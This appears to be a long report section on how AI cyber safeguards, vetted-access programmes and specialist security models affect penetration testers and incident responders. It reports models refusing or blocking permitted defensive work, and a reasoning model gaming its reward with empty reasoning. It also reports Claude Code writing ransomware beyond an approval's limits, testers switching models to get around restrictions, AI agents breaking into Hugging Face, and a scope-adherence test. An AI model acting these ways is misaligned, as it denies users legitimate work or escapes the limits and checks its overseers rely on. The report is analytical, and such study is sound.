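The Hugging Face case shows what can happen when a model refuses, but it is less informative about a model that never learned the material. A refusal is usually obvious, while a model that lacks the knowledge may give a wrong answer that looks right.

In the earlier log line, `updater.exe` opened the memory of LSASS. If a model refuses to discuss it, the responder loses a few minutes but knows that the question is still open and can search ATT&CK. A filtered model might instead give the wrong answer that the program is probably checking a login. The responder might then move on to the next alert, which could let an attacker steal the company's passwords.

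A filtered model would probably have accepted Hugging Face's log, unless the developer had also added safeguards. It could have put the events in order and listed the credentials that appeared in them, but it might have had more trouble recognising which failed attempts were important. Extra knowledge might not have helped much in identifying rootkits, since the human responders could not tell them from test code either.

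GLM 5.2's success therefore shows that the team benefited from a capable model that would read the log, but not how much of that benefit came from the model's knowledge of attacks.

Refusal rates do not show whether a model understands a log, because a filtered model might refuse nothing and still misread half the entries. Security teams need to check for refusals and ignorance separately. They can detect refusals by comparing the number of entries an agent processed with the number in the log. They can detect ignorance by adding a few events whose meaning they already know and checking whether the model explains them correctly.

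## Penetration testing and proof that a flaw can be exploited

An incident responder needs a model that can recognise an attack, while a penetration tester needs one that can help carry it out. Developers block that kind of help first, so testers have more to replace than other defenders. They can use working attack code, which security researchers have published for this purpose for decades.

### How a test proceeds

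Suppose a law firm hires testers to attack its network. The firm and the testers first agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, when, and what they must leave alone. The testers then find out which machines respond and what software they run. They compare that software with vulnerability records, look for configuration mistakes, and examine any programs the firm wrote itself. On one server they find DocShare 4.2, the fictional file-sharing program with the critical flaw.

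So far, a scanner could have done much of the work. Next, the testers try to exploit the flaw. If they succeed, they find out how far an intruder could get from there, for example whether the server holds a password that also opens the firm's client records. They then write a report that ranks the problems and suggests fixes. Once the firm has made the fixes, the testers often repeat the attack.

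### Why testers exploit what they find

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, defended testing whether flaws can be exploited when he spoke to the news site TechCrunch in July 2026. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, summarises his argument that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. An attacker may be unable to reach the flaw, it may depend on a rare configuration, or it may not allow what the developers fear.

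Any of these could be true of DocShare, whose score of 9.8 does not reflect the law firm's own settings. For example, a filter in front of the server might block the request that triggers the flaw, or the server might run under an account with too few rights for an intruder's commands to reach anything of value.

Fixes can also fail. An administrator may install the new version but forget to restart the server, or the vendor's patch may stop one form of the attack but miss another. Checking the version number on the disk won't catch either problem, but a tester can find the first by repeating the original attack and the second by trying variations.

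This checking matters more now that models find so many possible flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Anthropic counted more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, of which only 126 had led to published CVEs. The others may still be real, since maintainers need time to investigate and many bugs never get a CVE, but someone has to work out which ones matter. SRLabs, a security research company, argues that AI has moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to verifying them.

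A failed attempt to exploit a flaw is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the testers may have lacked the time or skill. A tester who relies on a model that is poor at exploitation could wrongly tell a client that a flaw is harmless.

### What the public archives hold

Testers can get attack code from several free collections. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* gives their sizes in February 2026:

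- Exploit-DB, an archive of code that people send in, held 46,991 exploits. Reviewers verify some of them.
- Metasploit had 2,628 exploits, all built to work in one framework, so a tester can use them in much the same way.
- Nuclei, a scanner for web systems, had 12,644 templates, which tell it how to check for particular problems.

GitHub, the code-sharing site, also hosts many exploits. It once removed an exploit for ProxyLogon, a flaw in Microsoft's mail server, but changed its policy after security researchers objected. It now allows material that both attackers and defenders can use, though it may intervene when someone uses the site to deliver attacks.

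These collections have different uses. A scanner template can check hundreds of servers for a known flaw in a few minutes, but it may not show what an intruder could do with the flaw. A Metasploit module, if one exists for that flaw, can show this. A proof of concept, the most common kind of entry, is usually a short piece of code or a list of steps that triggers the flaw. It may only crash the program, in which case a tester would need to do more work to show the law firm that its files can be stolen.

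### How many flaws have a public exploit

About one CVE in five has public attack code. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the largest study so far, compared 470,921 reports from 13 platforms with the 234,982 CVEs published by July 2024 and found a proof of concept for 49,667 CVEs, or 21.1 percent. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because only 18.5 percent of the reports mentioned a CVE number and some of the others must describe flaws that have one.

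More recent figures are similar. VulnCheck, a vulnerability data company, tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the CVEs issued in 2025. It counted over 48,000 new CVEs that year, so roughly 22 percent had an exploit.

Archives that cover a fifth of flaws might be enough if they included the ones attackers use, since attackers used only about 1 percent of the 2025 CVEs by the end of the year, according to VulnCheck (2026). But about a third of the 2025 CVEs that ransomware gangs exploited still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so a tester working only from archives could not have shown a client what those gangs were able to do with them.

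Relying on public exploit code is a particular problem for testing new flaws. VulnCheck (2026) found that 28.96 percent of the flaws it added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 had been attacked on or before the day their CVE was published. Testers are unlikely to have public code by then unless someone released it before the CVE.

### How often the code works

Dang and colleagues asked eight security experts to reproduce 150 flaws using published reports. Only 42, or 28 percent, worked as described. The reports typically lacked about 30 percent of the information a reader needs, especially how to set up the vulnerable software and how to trigger the flaw. When the researchers combined reports from several sites and used a language model to fill in missing details and diagnose errors, the share rose to 78.7 percent.

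Repairing an exploit script is largely ordinary technical work, such as finding the right version of a library or working out why the script stops. A filtered model that can program should therefore be able to help testers with it. A model with a strict classifier might refuse because the script is an exploit.

Automated agents face the same difficulty. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026) presents TAILOR, a system that reproduces flaws from their CVEs. It succeeded on 112 of 200 flaws. Of the 88 failures, 52 occurred while building a working copy of the vulnerable software and only 16 while trying to exploit the flaw. The other 20 failed the final check.

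A tester has one advantage over TAILOR, because the client has already built the system. Careful testers may still want to work on a copy, since an exploit that crashes a hospital's booking server does real harm. TAILOR also did worse on older flaws, and old software is common on clients' networks. It reproduced 44.9 percent of flaws from 2024 or earlier, compared with 64.4 percent of those from 2025.

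Published code also gave TAILOR only a modest advantage. TAILOR reproduced 64.5 percent of the flaws when the NVD linked to a proof of concept and 53.1 percent when it did not. The comparison covered fewer than 200 flaws, so chance could explain the gap. A clear description of the flaw may help a capable agent more than published code does.

### Fake and malicious exploits

Much of the recent growth in public exploits comes from AI-generated code, and VulnCheck found that a lot of this code is fake or does not work. This wastes testers' time and makes patching decisions worse. Defenders often treat a public exploit as a sign that a flaw is risky, as VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon notes in comments published by CIO Dive. That sign becomes less reliable if anyone can generate a convincing but useless exploit in a minute.

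Some published exploits attack the person who runs them. *DevPhish* (2024), a study of how attackers deceive software developers, cites a 2023 report from the news site BleepingComputer about GitHub pages that offered exploits for supposedly unknown flaws and installed malware on Windows and Linux machines. Testers are attractive targets because their computers may hold clients' passwords and lists of unfixed weaknesses.

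*Unveiling A Hidden Risk* (2024) looked for malicious projects among GitHub projects presented as educational, and found more of them every year. However, its definition of malicious is broad enough to include projects that openly share ransomware source code, which are dangerous if misused but do not trick a tester who downloads them.

Testers can protect themselves by reading the code first and running it on an isolated machine. A restricted model should be able to help with the reading. For example, if a script that supposedly tests a web server also downloads a program and hides it in a system folder, a good coding model can point this out without knowing anything about the flaw.

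The archives may also grow more slowly in future. IBM suggests that security researchers may be starting to share less. It says that in the past, one person would write about a technique, another would build a tool and a third would work out how to detect it. Less sharing would hurt testers who rely on public code more than it would hurt those who can write their own.

### Where the archives have nothing

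Exploit archives, like vulnerability databases, do not cover software that a client wrote for itself, such as the law firm's client portal, so the testers have to find its flaws themselves. Many clients pay for a test mainly to find these flaws, since a scanner can already check their commercial software.

Archives also list flaws one at a time, whereas intruders combine them. Suppose the portal reveals which email addresses have accounts, allows unlimited password guesses, and gives every employee access to all cases. A scanner might rate each problem as minor or miss it, but together they could expose every client's file.

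PentesterLab (2026), which trains testers, discusses a real example called wp2shell. A researcher could have stopped after finding what looked like a way around a permission check. Further work connected it to other weaknesses and eventually let an attacker run any code on the server. PentesterLab thinks AI agents may change this part of the work most, because they make it easy to keep asking what else an attacker could do with a small flaw. If so, a tester with only archives and scanners would fall further behind one with an unrestricted agent, even if both found the same first bug.

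Public exploit code often needs changes because its author may have written it for another version of the program or a server with different settings. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026) describes an engineer who had this problem as a defender. When a widely used exploit affects software in the engineer's service, the engineer needs to know whether attackers could adapt the public code to that service. Claude refused to help and told the engineer to use an older model, which also resisted.

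### A model that is better at finding than exploiting

Claude Opus 5 finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but completes fewer exploits. With its safeguards off, it would still be useful to most testers, because many flaws take little skill to exploit once found. For example, if the law firm's portal doesn't check who is requesting a document, a tester can prove the flaw by requesting someone else's document. Opus 5's weakness matters more for memory errors in programs such as browsers, where most of the work is turning a crash into control of the machine.

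Published code may also make up for part of that weakness. In the ExploitGym test, a model receives the source code of a vulnerable program and an input that triggers the flaw, much as a tester might start from a proof of concept. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on this test when each had two hours per flaw. Each model also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, so the comparison is not fully independent.

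The archives and a model like Opus 5 therefore complement each other fairly well. The model can search the client's code, where archives are useless, and the archives supply exploits for some flaws in commercial products. Neither reliably supplies a finished exploit for a difficult new flaw.

### What Opus 5's classifiers allow

For a tester without vetted access, the classifiers matter more than the model's skill. Anthropic applied Fable 5's cyber rules to Opus 5, with the main exception that Opus 5 may look for flaws in source code. The table shows how the rules affect each part of a test.

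| Part of the test | Opus 5 with standard safeguards |
|---|---|
| Finding out what a client's public systems run | Partly allowed |
| Searching source code for flaws | Allowed |
| Searching compiled programs for flaws | Blocked |
| Writing exploits and breaking in | Blocked |
| Gaining more rights and moving to other machines | Blocked |
| Fixing the flaws | Allowed |

Anthropic treats source code and compiled programs differently because defenders usually have the source code of what they protect, while attackers often have only the compiled version. It accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs, and testers are an obvious example. The law firm bought DocShare as a finished product and has no source code to give them, so a rule that stops outsiders from finding flaws in DocShare also stops the testers.

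The classifiers can also block work that Anthropic's rules allow. Techtipsy asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy security improvements to a product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it during the repair. Anthropic classes repairing known flaws as benign, so this was presumably a mistake.

Such mistakes should be rarer with Opus 5, whose classifiers Anthropic expected to intervene about 85 percent less often than Fable 5's. But this helps testers little, because the blocks on exploits and break-ins are nearly as thorough as before.

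Anthropic has also tried offering a strong model's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer a model directly and much lower when the user receives only a finished product, such as a patch. Anthropic's Claude Security service uses Mythos 5 to scan a company's code and returns each suspected flaw with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix. This may be enough for a company that owns its code, but a penetration tester would still have to prove that the suspected flaws can be exploited.

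### Testers who work around the restrictions

Some professionals say the restrictions have changed which models they use. Antipov reports that Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, thinks these restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM. An employee of a smartphone component maker, which had no vetted access, said the model stopped as soon as it recognised a security task. Others complained that even after the developer had approved them, the same request might get a full answer one day and a refusal another.

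Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, which trades in exploits for unknown flaws, said his colleagues use leading commercial models mostly for reverse engineering. They use models that run on their own machines to find flaws and write exploits. The main reason he gave was secrecy, because an unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars and sending it to another company risks a leak. Crowdfense would probably keep this work in-house even if commercial models never refused to do it.

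Some researchers were not much bothered, because they look for flaws themselves and use models only to explain unfamiliar code or write small tools.

These accounts show that some testers have switched to open-weight models, but not how many have, or whether they find as many flaws as before. Journalists who write about refusals tend to hear from people whose requests were refused. A fair comparison would give similar testers either an open-weight model or an unrestricted commercial one and count the flaws each group proves can be exploited.

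Vetted access solved the problem for some people. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April about new settings in Git, a common programming tool, and being refused. Helton, who attacks systems with their owners' permission, applied to Anthropic's programme and was approved within days. The approval excluded ransomware, but Claude Code still wrote some when asked. In this case, the identity check was a stronger safeguard than the remaining limits on the model.

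### The argument for blocking exploits

Anthropic treats finding flaws differently from exploiting them because the two help different people. Software maintainers learn what to fix from reports of flaws, and Anthropic cites a long-held view in the security community that such reports help defenders more than attackers. An exploit directly helps an attacker. A model that writes exploits automatically could also start from a public report or a patch, so every fix would give attackers a quick way into machines that don't yet have it.

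Schneier points out in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that OpenAI had switched off the safety filters on the models that broke into Hugging Face. Most organisations take longer to patch a flaw than a strong model takes to write an exploit for it, so delaying attackers even briefly protects many organisations.

So far, though, the spread of exploit code has not led attackers to use a larger share of known flaws. VulnCheck (2026) reports that the ratio of flaws newly known to be exploited to new CVEs fell from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. The number of exploited flaws still rose by 10 percent over the previous six months, and it might have risen faster if the leading models had written exploits for anyone who asked.

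Bianco's objection that attackers can use open-weight models is strongest for easy exploits. For difficult ones, its strength depends on how close open-weight models are to the best commercial ones, and a gap of even a few months gives defenders time to patch.

As a compromise, Irregular suggests that a model could refuse to write exploits for newly public flaws but help with older ones that most organisations should have patched. Attackers would lose help when it is most valuable to them. Testers would get help with the old software they often find, but Metasploit is also most likely to have modules for those older flaws already. A client that runs DocShare wants to know in the first week whether the new flaw exposes its files, and the model would refuse to help the tester that week.

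Checking who is asking avoids that problem, but testing firms face an extra step. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) covers only work on an organisation's own systems by default, so a firm has to apply separately before it can use the model to test clients' systems.

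## Specialist security models and vetted access

A defender blocked by a developer's safeguards can run a specialist security model on their team's own machines or apply for vetted access to a strong commercial model. The main risks are that the specialist model is not good enough for the job and that approval for vetted access does not arrive in time.

### How Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B

Cisco built a security model by further training Llama 3.1-8B, a general open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on security text. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) describe the data collection and training in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*.

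The team started a crawler from a list of security websites and let it follow links only from pages that passed a relevance filter. The first filter looked for any of about 800 security terms, but it let in many irrelevant pages. The team then had one of Google's Gemini models label 26,000 documents as related to security or not, and trained a small classifier on the labels. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.924 on documents it had not seen.

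Ordinary quality filters worked poorly on security text. Many web collections exclude pages that do not look like normal English, and CVE descriptions often don't, because they are full of code and abbreviations. Some of the filters that Kassianik and colleagues tried also removed pages from the CVE and ATT&CK databases, so they abandoned most of those filters. A developer of general models who uses similar filters may be removing some security records by accident.

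The team kept about 25 gibibytes of text, or 5.1 billion tokens, from more than 4 tebibytes of raw data. A later Cisco report gives the token count as 8 billion. The team then continued the model's pretraining on security text only, still training it to predict the next token.

The resulting base model has more security knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Cisco fixed this by training the model first on example requests with good answers (instruction tuning), then on which of two answers people would prefer.

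In 2026 Cisco added a version that reasons before it answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*. They tuned the base model on about two million examples generated with Gemini 2.5 Flash. More than a quarter concerned security, and about a third were mathematics and programming. In a final stage, the model wrote five answers to each question and a program rewarded the correct ones.

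The program checked only the final answer, so the model soon began to give correct answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive. The penalty gives an analyst some reasoning to read, but it does not guarantee that the reasoning is sound.

### What CTIBench asks

Cisco tested these models on CTIBench, a public set of tests on threat intelligence. Four of its five parts come up repeatedly in work on specialist models:

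| Part of CTIBench | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer 2,500 questions on subjects such as ATT&CK, security standards and data protection law |
| Root cause mapping | Read a CVE's description and name the type of weakness, from a list of more than 900 |
| Severity prediction | Work out a CVSS score from a description |
| Technique extraction | Read an account of an attack and list the ATT&CK techniques in it |

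The correct answer to the root cause question for the invented DocShare flaw would be CWE-78, because the flaw lets an attacker run operating system commands. Many weakness types differ only slightly, so matching words in the description is not enough.

Kassianik and colleagues used only multiple choice and root cause mapping, because a base model cannot follow the instructions for the other parts.

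| Model | Multiple choice | Root cause mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.3% | 63.0% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 66.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 67.8% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 65.9% |

Further training made the small model about as good at these tasks as a model almost nine times its size. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini was slightly uneven because the base models got five worked examples with each question and GPT-4o-mini got none.

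The training did not raise Foundation-Sec-8B's scores on broader security tests. The model matched Llama 3.1-8B on CyberMetric and scored about a point lower on SecBench. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by 2.4 points. It probably gained so much in root cause mapping because that task closely resembles the CVE records in the training text.

All the general models in the table date from 2024, so the scores no longer show how a specialist compares with what a defender could use today.

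### Primus, and who teaches the specialist

The security company Trend Micro published a similar project, *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), two months before Foundation-Sec. The team first gathered about 191 million tokens from reliable sources, roughly half of them vulnerability records. They then trained a classifier to recognise similar text and ran it over FineWeb, a large cleaned collection of web pages. It found 15.3 billion tokens, but only 2.57 billion remained after the team removed duplicate pages.

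Training Llama 3.1-8B on both sets raised its combined score on security tests by 15.88 percent. Yu and colleagues then used 835 examples to restore the model's ability to follow instructions. About 500 of these were everyday security tasks such as explaining an alert or analysing a suspicious command.

Cisco and Trend Micro relied on general models as teachers. GPT-4o wrote the answers to Trend Micro's examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped judge them. For a reasoning version, Trend Micro asked OpenAI's o1-preview to work through CTIBench questions and kept only the correct solutions. o1-preview got 806 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions right, but only 231 of 1,000 severity scores and 2 of 60 technique questions. The specialist model therefore had almost no worked examples of technique questions, the task that a threat analyst might most want help with.

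If every strong general model were filtered or refused such requests, developers of specialist models would lose their teacher models as well as their base models. They can depend less on a teacher's own knowledge by giving it the facts. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Dream did this for its MiST models. Dream gave a small general model one security document at a time, such as a CVE record or a detection rule, and had it rewrite the document as a textbook chapter, a blog post or a set of questions and answers. The teacher mostly had to rephrase the document. A filtered model could perhaps do the same, since it can use facts supplied in the prompt.

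### If the base model had been filtered

Llama and the other base models were trained on text about attacks before any security company trained them further. A company that started from a base model trained on filtered data would have to supply that text itself.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing biology text. The makers of specialist models use far more text than that:

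| Specialist model | Tokens of further training text | Compared with 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| MiST | About 1.2 billion | 4 times as much |
| Primus | 2.76 billion | 9 times |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 5.1 billion | 17 times |

On these figures, a company with the weights and an ordinary budget for a specialist model could probably restore many of the facts a filter removed. It would have little trouble finding the text, since Trend Micro collected billions of tokens of it from the open web.

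But the comparison is only rough. O'Brien and colleagues tried at most 300 million tokens, so their models might have withstood more. The makers of the specialist models may have needed much less text than they chose to use, or more if they had started with a filtered base model. Llama already had some security knowledge, and 5.1 billion tokens raised its multiple-choice score by only about four points. Nobody has measured how quickly a model that started near zero would improve.

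The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Ovadia and colleagues trained one model on their rewritten documents and another on about twice as much ordinary security text, and the first did better on nearly every test. The result also depends on the measure of recovery. When Glarou and Jaggi measured text prediction instead of exam answers, filtered models caught up after training on about 1/3,000 as much text as O'Brien and colleagues' models had resisted.

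Opus 5's results suggest that more reading alone may not restore a model's skill at exploitation. A company rebuilding a model for penetration testers would probably need to add practice on real targets.

Only someone who has the weights can do any of this, so a hospital could not retrain Claude or GPT-6.

### OpenAI's models for approved defenders

For commercial models, the developer has to supply the professional version. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less. It has already closed the model to new users and will remove it from its API on 1 February 2027.

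In August 2026 OpenAI divided its programme for defenders, Daybreak, into two tiers. Blue is for work such as malware analysis, incident response, writing detection rules and checking patches. Red adds penetration testing and vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply for it. According to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*, Red members also get OpenAI's "purpose-trained cybersecurity models".

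The first of these was GPT-5.6-Cyber. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that the model completed 95 percent of advanced security requests in an OpenAI test, compared with 1.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard safeguards. Most of that difference presumably comes from fewer refusals rather than greater skill, but security testers need a model that can do the work and doesn't refuse it.

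GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November and is much better at exploitation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) reports that the model produced working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same setup. On ExploitGym, it scored 48.5 percent, up from 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI built it on a newer general model, GPT-6 Astra, so some of the improvement would have come without security training.

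Testers must also stay within the systems a client has authorised. In a test with tempting targets outside the permitted scope, GPT-6 Cyber avoided them 99.93 percent of the time, and every time when given its usual safety instructions.

OpenAI released the model to only a small number of approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes this to concern that the model, in the wrong hands, could greatly increase cyberattacks. The table shows what each group of users could get in late November.

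| Model | Everyone | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
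| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

The exception is for Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval.

An incident responder with only Blue approval therefore gets no extra help from OpenAI's newest general models. If GPT-6.2 Astra refuses to read a log full of exploit code, the responder has to go back to GPT-6 Sol. Vetted access is meant to let defenders keep using the best general model, but here only organisations that OpenAI trusts with offensive work can do so.

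Users are also left with little if a developer withdraws access. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) makes the related point that releasing a restricted model like GPT-5.5-Cyber does not give other developers reusable training data.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three. The new levels cover Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models in those families, so a vetted responder can use Anthropic's strongest public models. The table lists Anthropic's terms as of early December.

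| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Target for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development, building attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized | Attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software, with their owners' permission | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

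Every tier bans some activities, including denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. A client that wants to know whether its website could survive a flood of traffic would need another tool.

Malware analysts outside the programme may now get less help than Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 suggested. In October, Anthropic warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on its general models. Analysts who relied on the public model now have a good reason to apply to the programme.

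The Red Team tier is hard for newcomers to enter. A testing firm needs a recognised credential, such as an accreditation or recent credit for a CVE. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, have at least two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference. These requirements are reasonable ways to distinguish testing firms from criminal ones, but they exclude skilled freelancers, who can apply only for the Defense tier.

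Some organisations may not be granted access at all. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and whether its customers are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies. For defenders who are refused access, a model that runs on their own machines may be the only dependable choice.

A firm must join the programme before it can request the separate approval for client work. The target for deciding on that request is about one week. The firm's own staff must operate the model, and the client receives a finished product, such as a report or a patch.

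OpenAI does not let Daybreak members use their access for customers either, but it has a separate scheme for security firms. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners including NCC Group, SpecterOps and CrowdStrike. These partners can use the restricted models for clients' penetration tests and incident response, but the clients do not get access to the models.

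### Applying during an attack

In October, Anthropic aimed to answer applications for vetted access within seven business days. A company that discovered an intruder on a Monday, found that its usual model refused to read the logs, and applied that afternoon could have expected an answer by Wednesday of the following week. By comparison, the agents that broke into Hugging Face finished within four and a half days.

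The Defense tier has a two-day target, so the answer would be due on Wednesday of the same week. That is soon enough to help rebuild the timeline and find out which passwords the intruder took, but probably too late to help stop a fast intruder. However, Anthropic may ask for more information instead of giving a decision.

The company must also confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December it will need phishing-resistant authentication, and Defense members can no longer use long-lived API keys. A company with weak security is more likely to have an intruder and less likely to meet these conditions. Anthropic also recommends applying from a company email address, which may be a problem if the intruder is reading the company's email or has taken it offline.

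Approval doesn't always take effect immediately. On Anthropic's Pro and Team plans, access starts automatically, but on an Enterprise plan an administrator must assign it to the right people. Customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five more business days. OpenAI's members must turn on reduced refusals, which are off by default. An administrator who is busy rebuilding servers may not get to these steps quickly.

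An outside incident response firm new to Anthropic's programme would need even longer. Even if both reviews met their targets, it would wait two days to join the Defense tier and about a week for approval to do client work. A penetration testing firm would need about three weeks.

Someone who has not applied for access in advance can probably get the use of a strong commercial model most quickly by hiring a firm that is already approved for client work. A team with enough hardware could instead switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did with GLM 5.2. Neither option is easy to arrange in a few hours. Anthropic also warns that its safeguards may block some permitted work even for approved users.

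### Do separate models keep pace?

Small specialist models can match much larger general models on narrow tasks, but they fall behind quickly on broader ones. The table compares Cisco's reasoning model with two general models that Yang and colleagues also tested. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the same size as Cisco's model but newer than the Llama model that Cisco started from.

| Test | Cisco's reasoning model | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5 |
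|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause mapping, CTIBench | 75.3% | 54.2% | 72.8% |
| The same task on newer records | 70.4% | 46.4% | 70.1% |
| Multiple choice, CTIBench | 69.1% | 64.9% | 81.9% |
| Technique extraction, CTIBench (F1) | 49.1% | 40.8% | 57.8% |
| Broad security knowledge, SecBench | 72.5% | 83.5% | 88.8% |
| Security standards, CyberMetric | 84.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% |

Cisco's model beat GPT-5 only at naming weakness types, and that lead almost disappeared on records from 2024 and 2025 that neither model was likely to have seen. Cisco's model also lost to Qwen3-8B, which had no special security training, on five of the ten security tests. Cisco's extra training could not fully make up for an older base model, so a specialist model needs a new base every year or so to stay competitive.

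Specialists built on newer bases do better. *RedSage*, which is built on Qwen3, improved on its base's average of 80.81 percent by up to 3.75 points across several security tests. On a harder set of tests, an 8-billion-parameter model from Ovadia and colleagues averaged 61.7 percent, compared with 48.6 percent for the Qwen3 model it started from. Foundation-Sec-8B averaged 53.5 percent on the same tests, and GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model from earlier in 2026, averaged 61.2 percent.

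That is a good result for a model that fits on one graphics card, but it does not show that specialist models have caught up with the leading models. Ovadia and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, which a defender would normally leave on. They also did not test log analysis, alert handling or long tasks with tools, where current general models have improved most.

A larger specialist can do more, though a general model of similar size may do almost as well. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) of the Spanish company Alias Robotics tested several models on hacking puzzles broken into 171 small steps. The company's 800-billion-parameter specialist solved 56.1 percent, and Mistral Large 4, a general model, solved 54.4 percent. Opus 5.5 solved only 29.2 percent, which is surprisingly low given its strong results elsewhere. Each model had one attempt and five actions per step, so the test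 measured quick solutions more than the long trial and error at which Opus does well.

The software around a model sometimes matters more than its training. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested eight models on five web applications with 118 known flaws. Without the source code, the general models found only 4 to 8 percent of them. Agents that followed a penetration tester's methods detected more than half of the flaws in an average family, about four times the rate of general agents. This supports writing down how good testers work, and a team could also give those instructions to a newer general model.

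Vetted versions of general models keep pace much better, though they can still lag slightly. GPT-6 Cyber, built on GPT-6 Astra, came out in November, and by the end of that month OpenAI's general range already included GPT-6.2 Astra. The delay matters little to Red members because they can use both, but a company that relies on its own 8-billion-parameter model doesn't have that option.

### Where a small local model is good enough

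Mayoral-Vilches also tested alias3-micro, a 4-billion-parameter specialist model that needs about 10 gigabytes of memory. It can write an answer or choose from a list of options without writing anything, which is much faster. The table gives its best score on each task across these modes, which slightly overstates its performance.

| Task | Same model before security training | alias3-micro | 800-billion-parameter specialist |
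|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising phishing emails | 72.0% | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| Deciding whether Java code is vulnerable | 71.0% | 90.2% | 97.5% |
| Judging findings from penetration tests | 93.1% | 95.8% | 93.1% |
| Extracting seven facts about a flaw, all correct | 47.0% | 48.3% | 87.9% |
| Answering questions about malware reports | 20.3% | 20.7% | 29.7% |
| Investigating an incident from log data | 29.8% | 31.0% | 72.6% |
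| Finding real attacks in a queue of alerts | 5.7% | 6.0% | 7.8% |

The small model did well at sorting one item into a few categories, such as deciding whether an email is phishing. Security training helped a lot with two of these tasks. The larger model did worse on phishing partly because it had to write out its answers, without the fast mode.

For malware reports and incident investigation, security training barely improved results, while a larger model was clearly better. These tasks require a model to connect evidence from several places, and a few billion parameters do not seem to be enough for that. A team with somewhat better hardware could use the company's 30-billion-parameter model, which needs about 36 gigabytes of memory and answered 57.1 percent of the incident questions correctly. None of the models was useful for the alert queue.

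A small local model is therefore good enough for a first pass over large amounts of confidential material. alias3-micro can check 80 files a second for indicators of compromise. A company could also use a small specialist model to label CVEs by weakness type or pick out code for a programmer to review. A person or a stronger model should handle the low-confidence results and check a sample of what the small model rules out.

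The alias3-micro model is not a substitute for a strong model during a breach. It would give a wrong answer more than two times in three when asked to investigate an incident. With raw log data, which is often what a responder has at the start, its best score fell to 13.1 percent, and even the 800-billion-parameter model scored only 39.3 percent.
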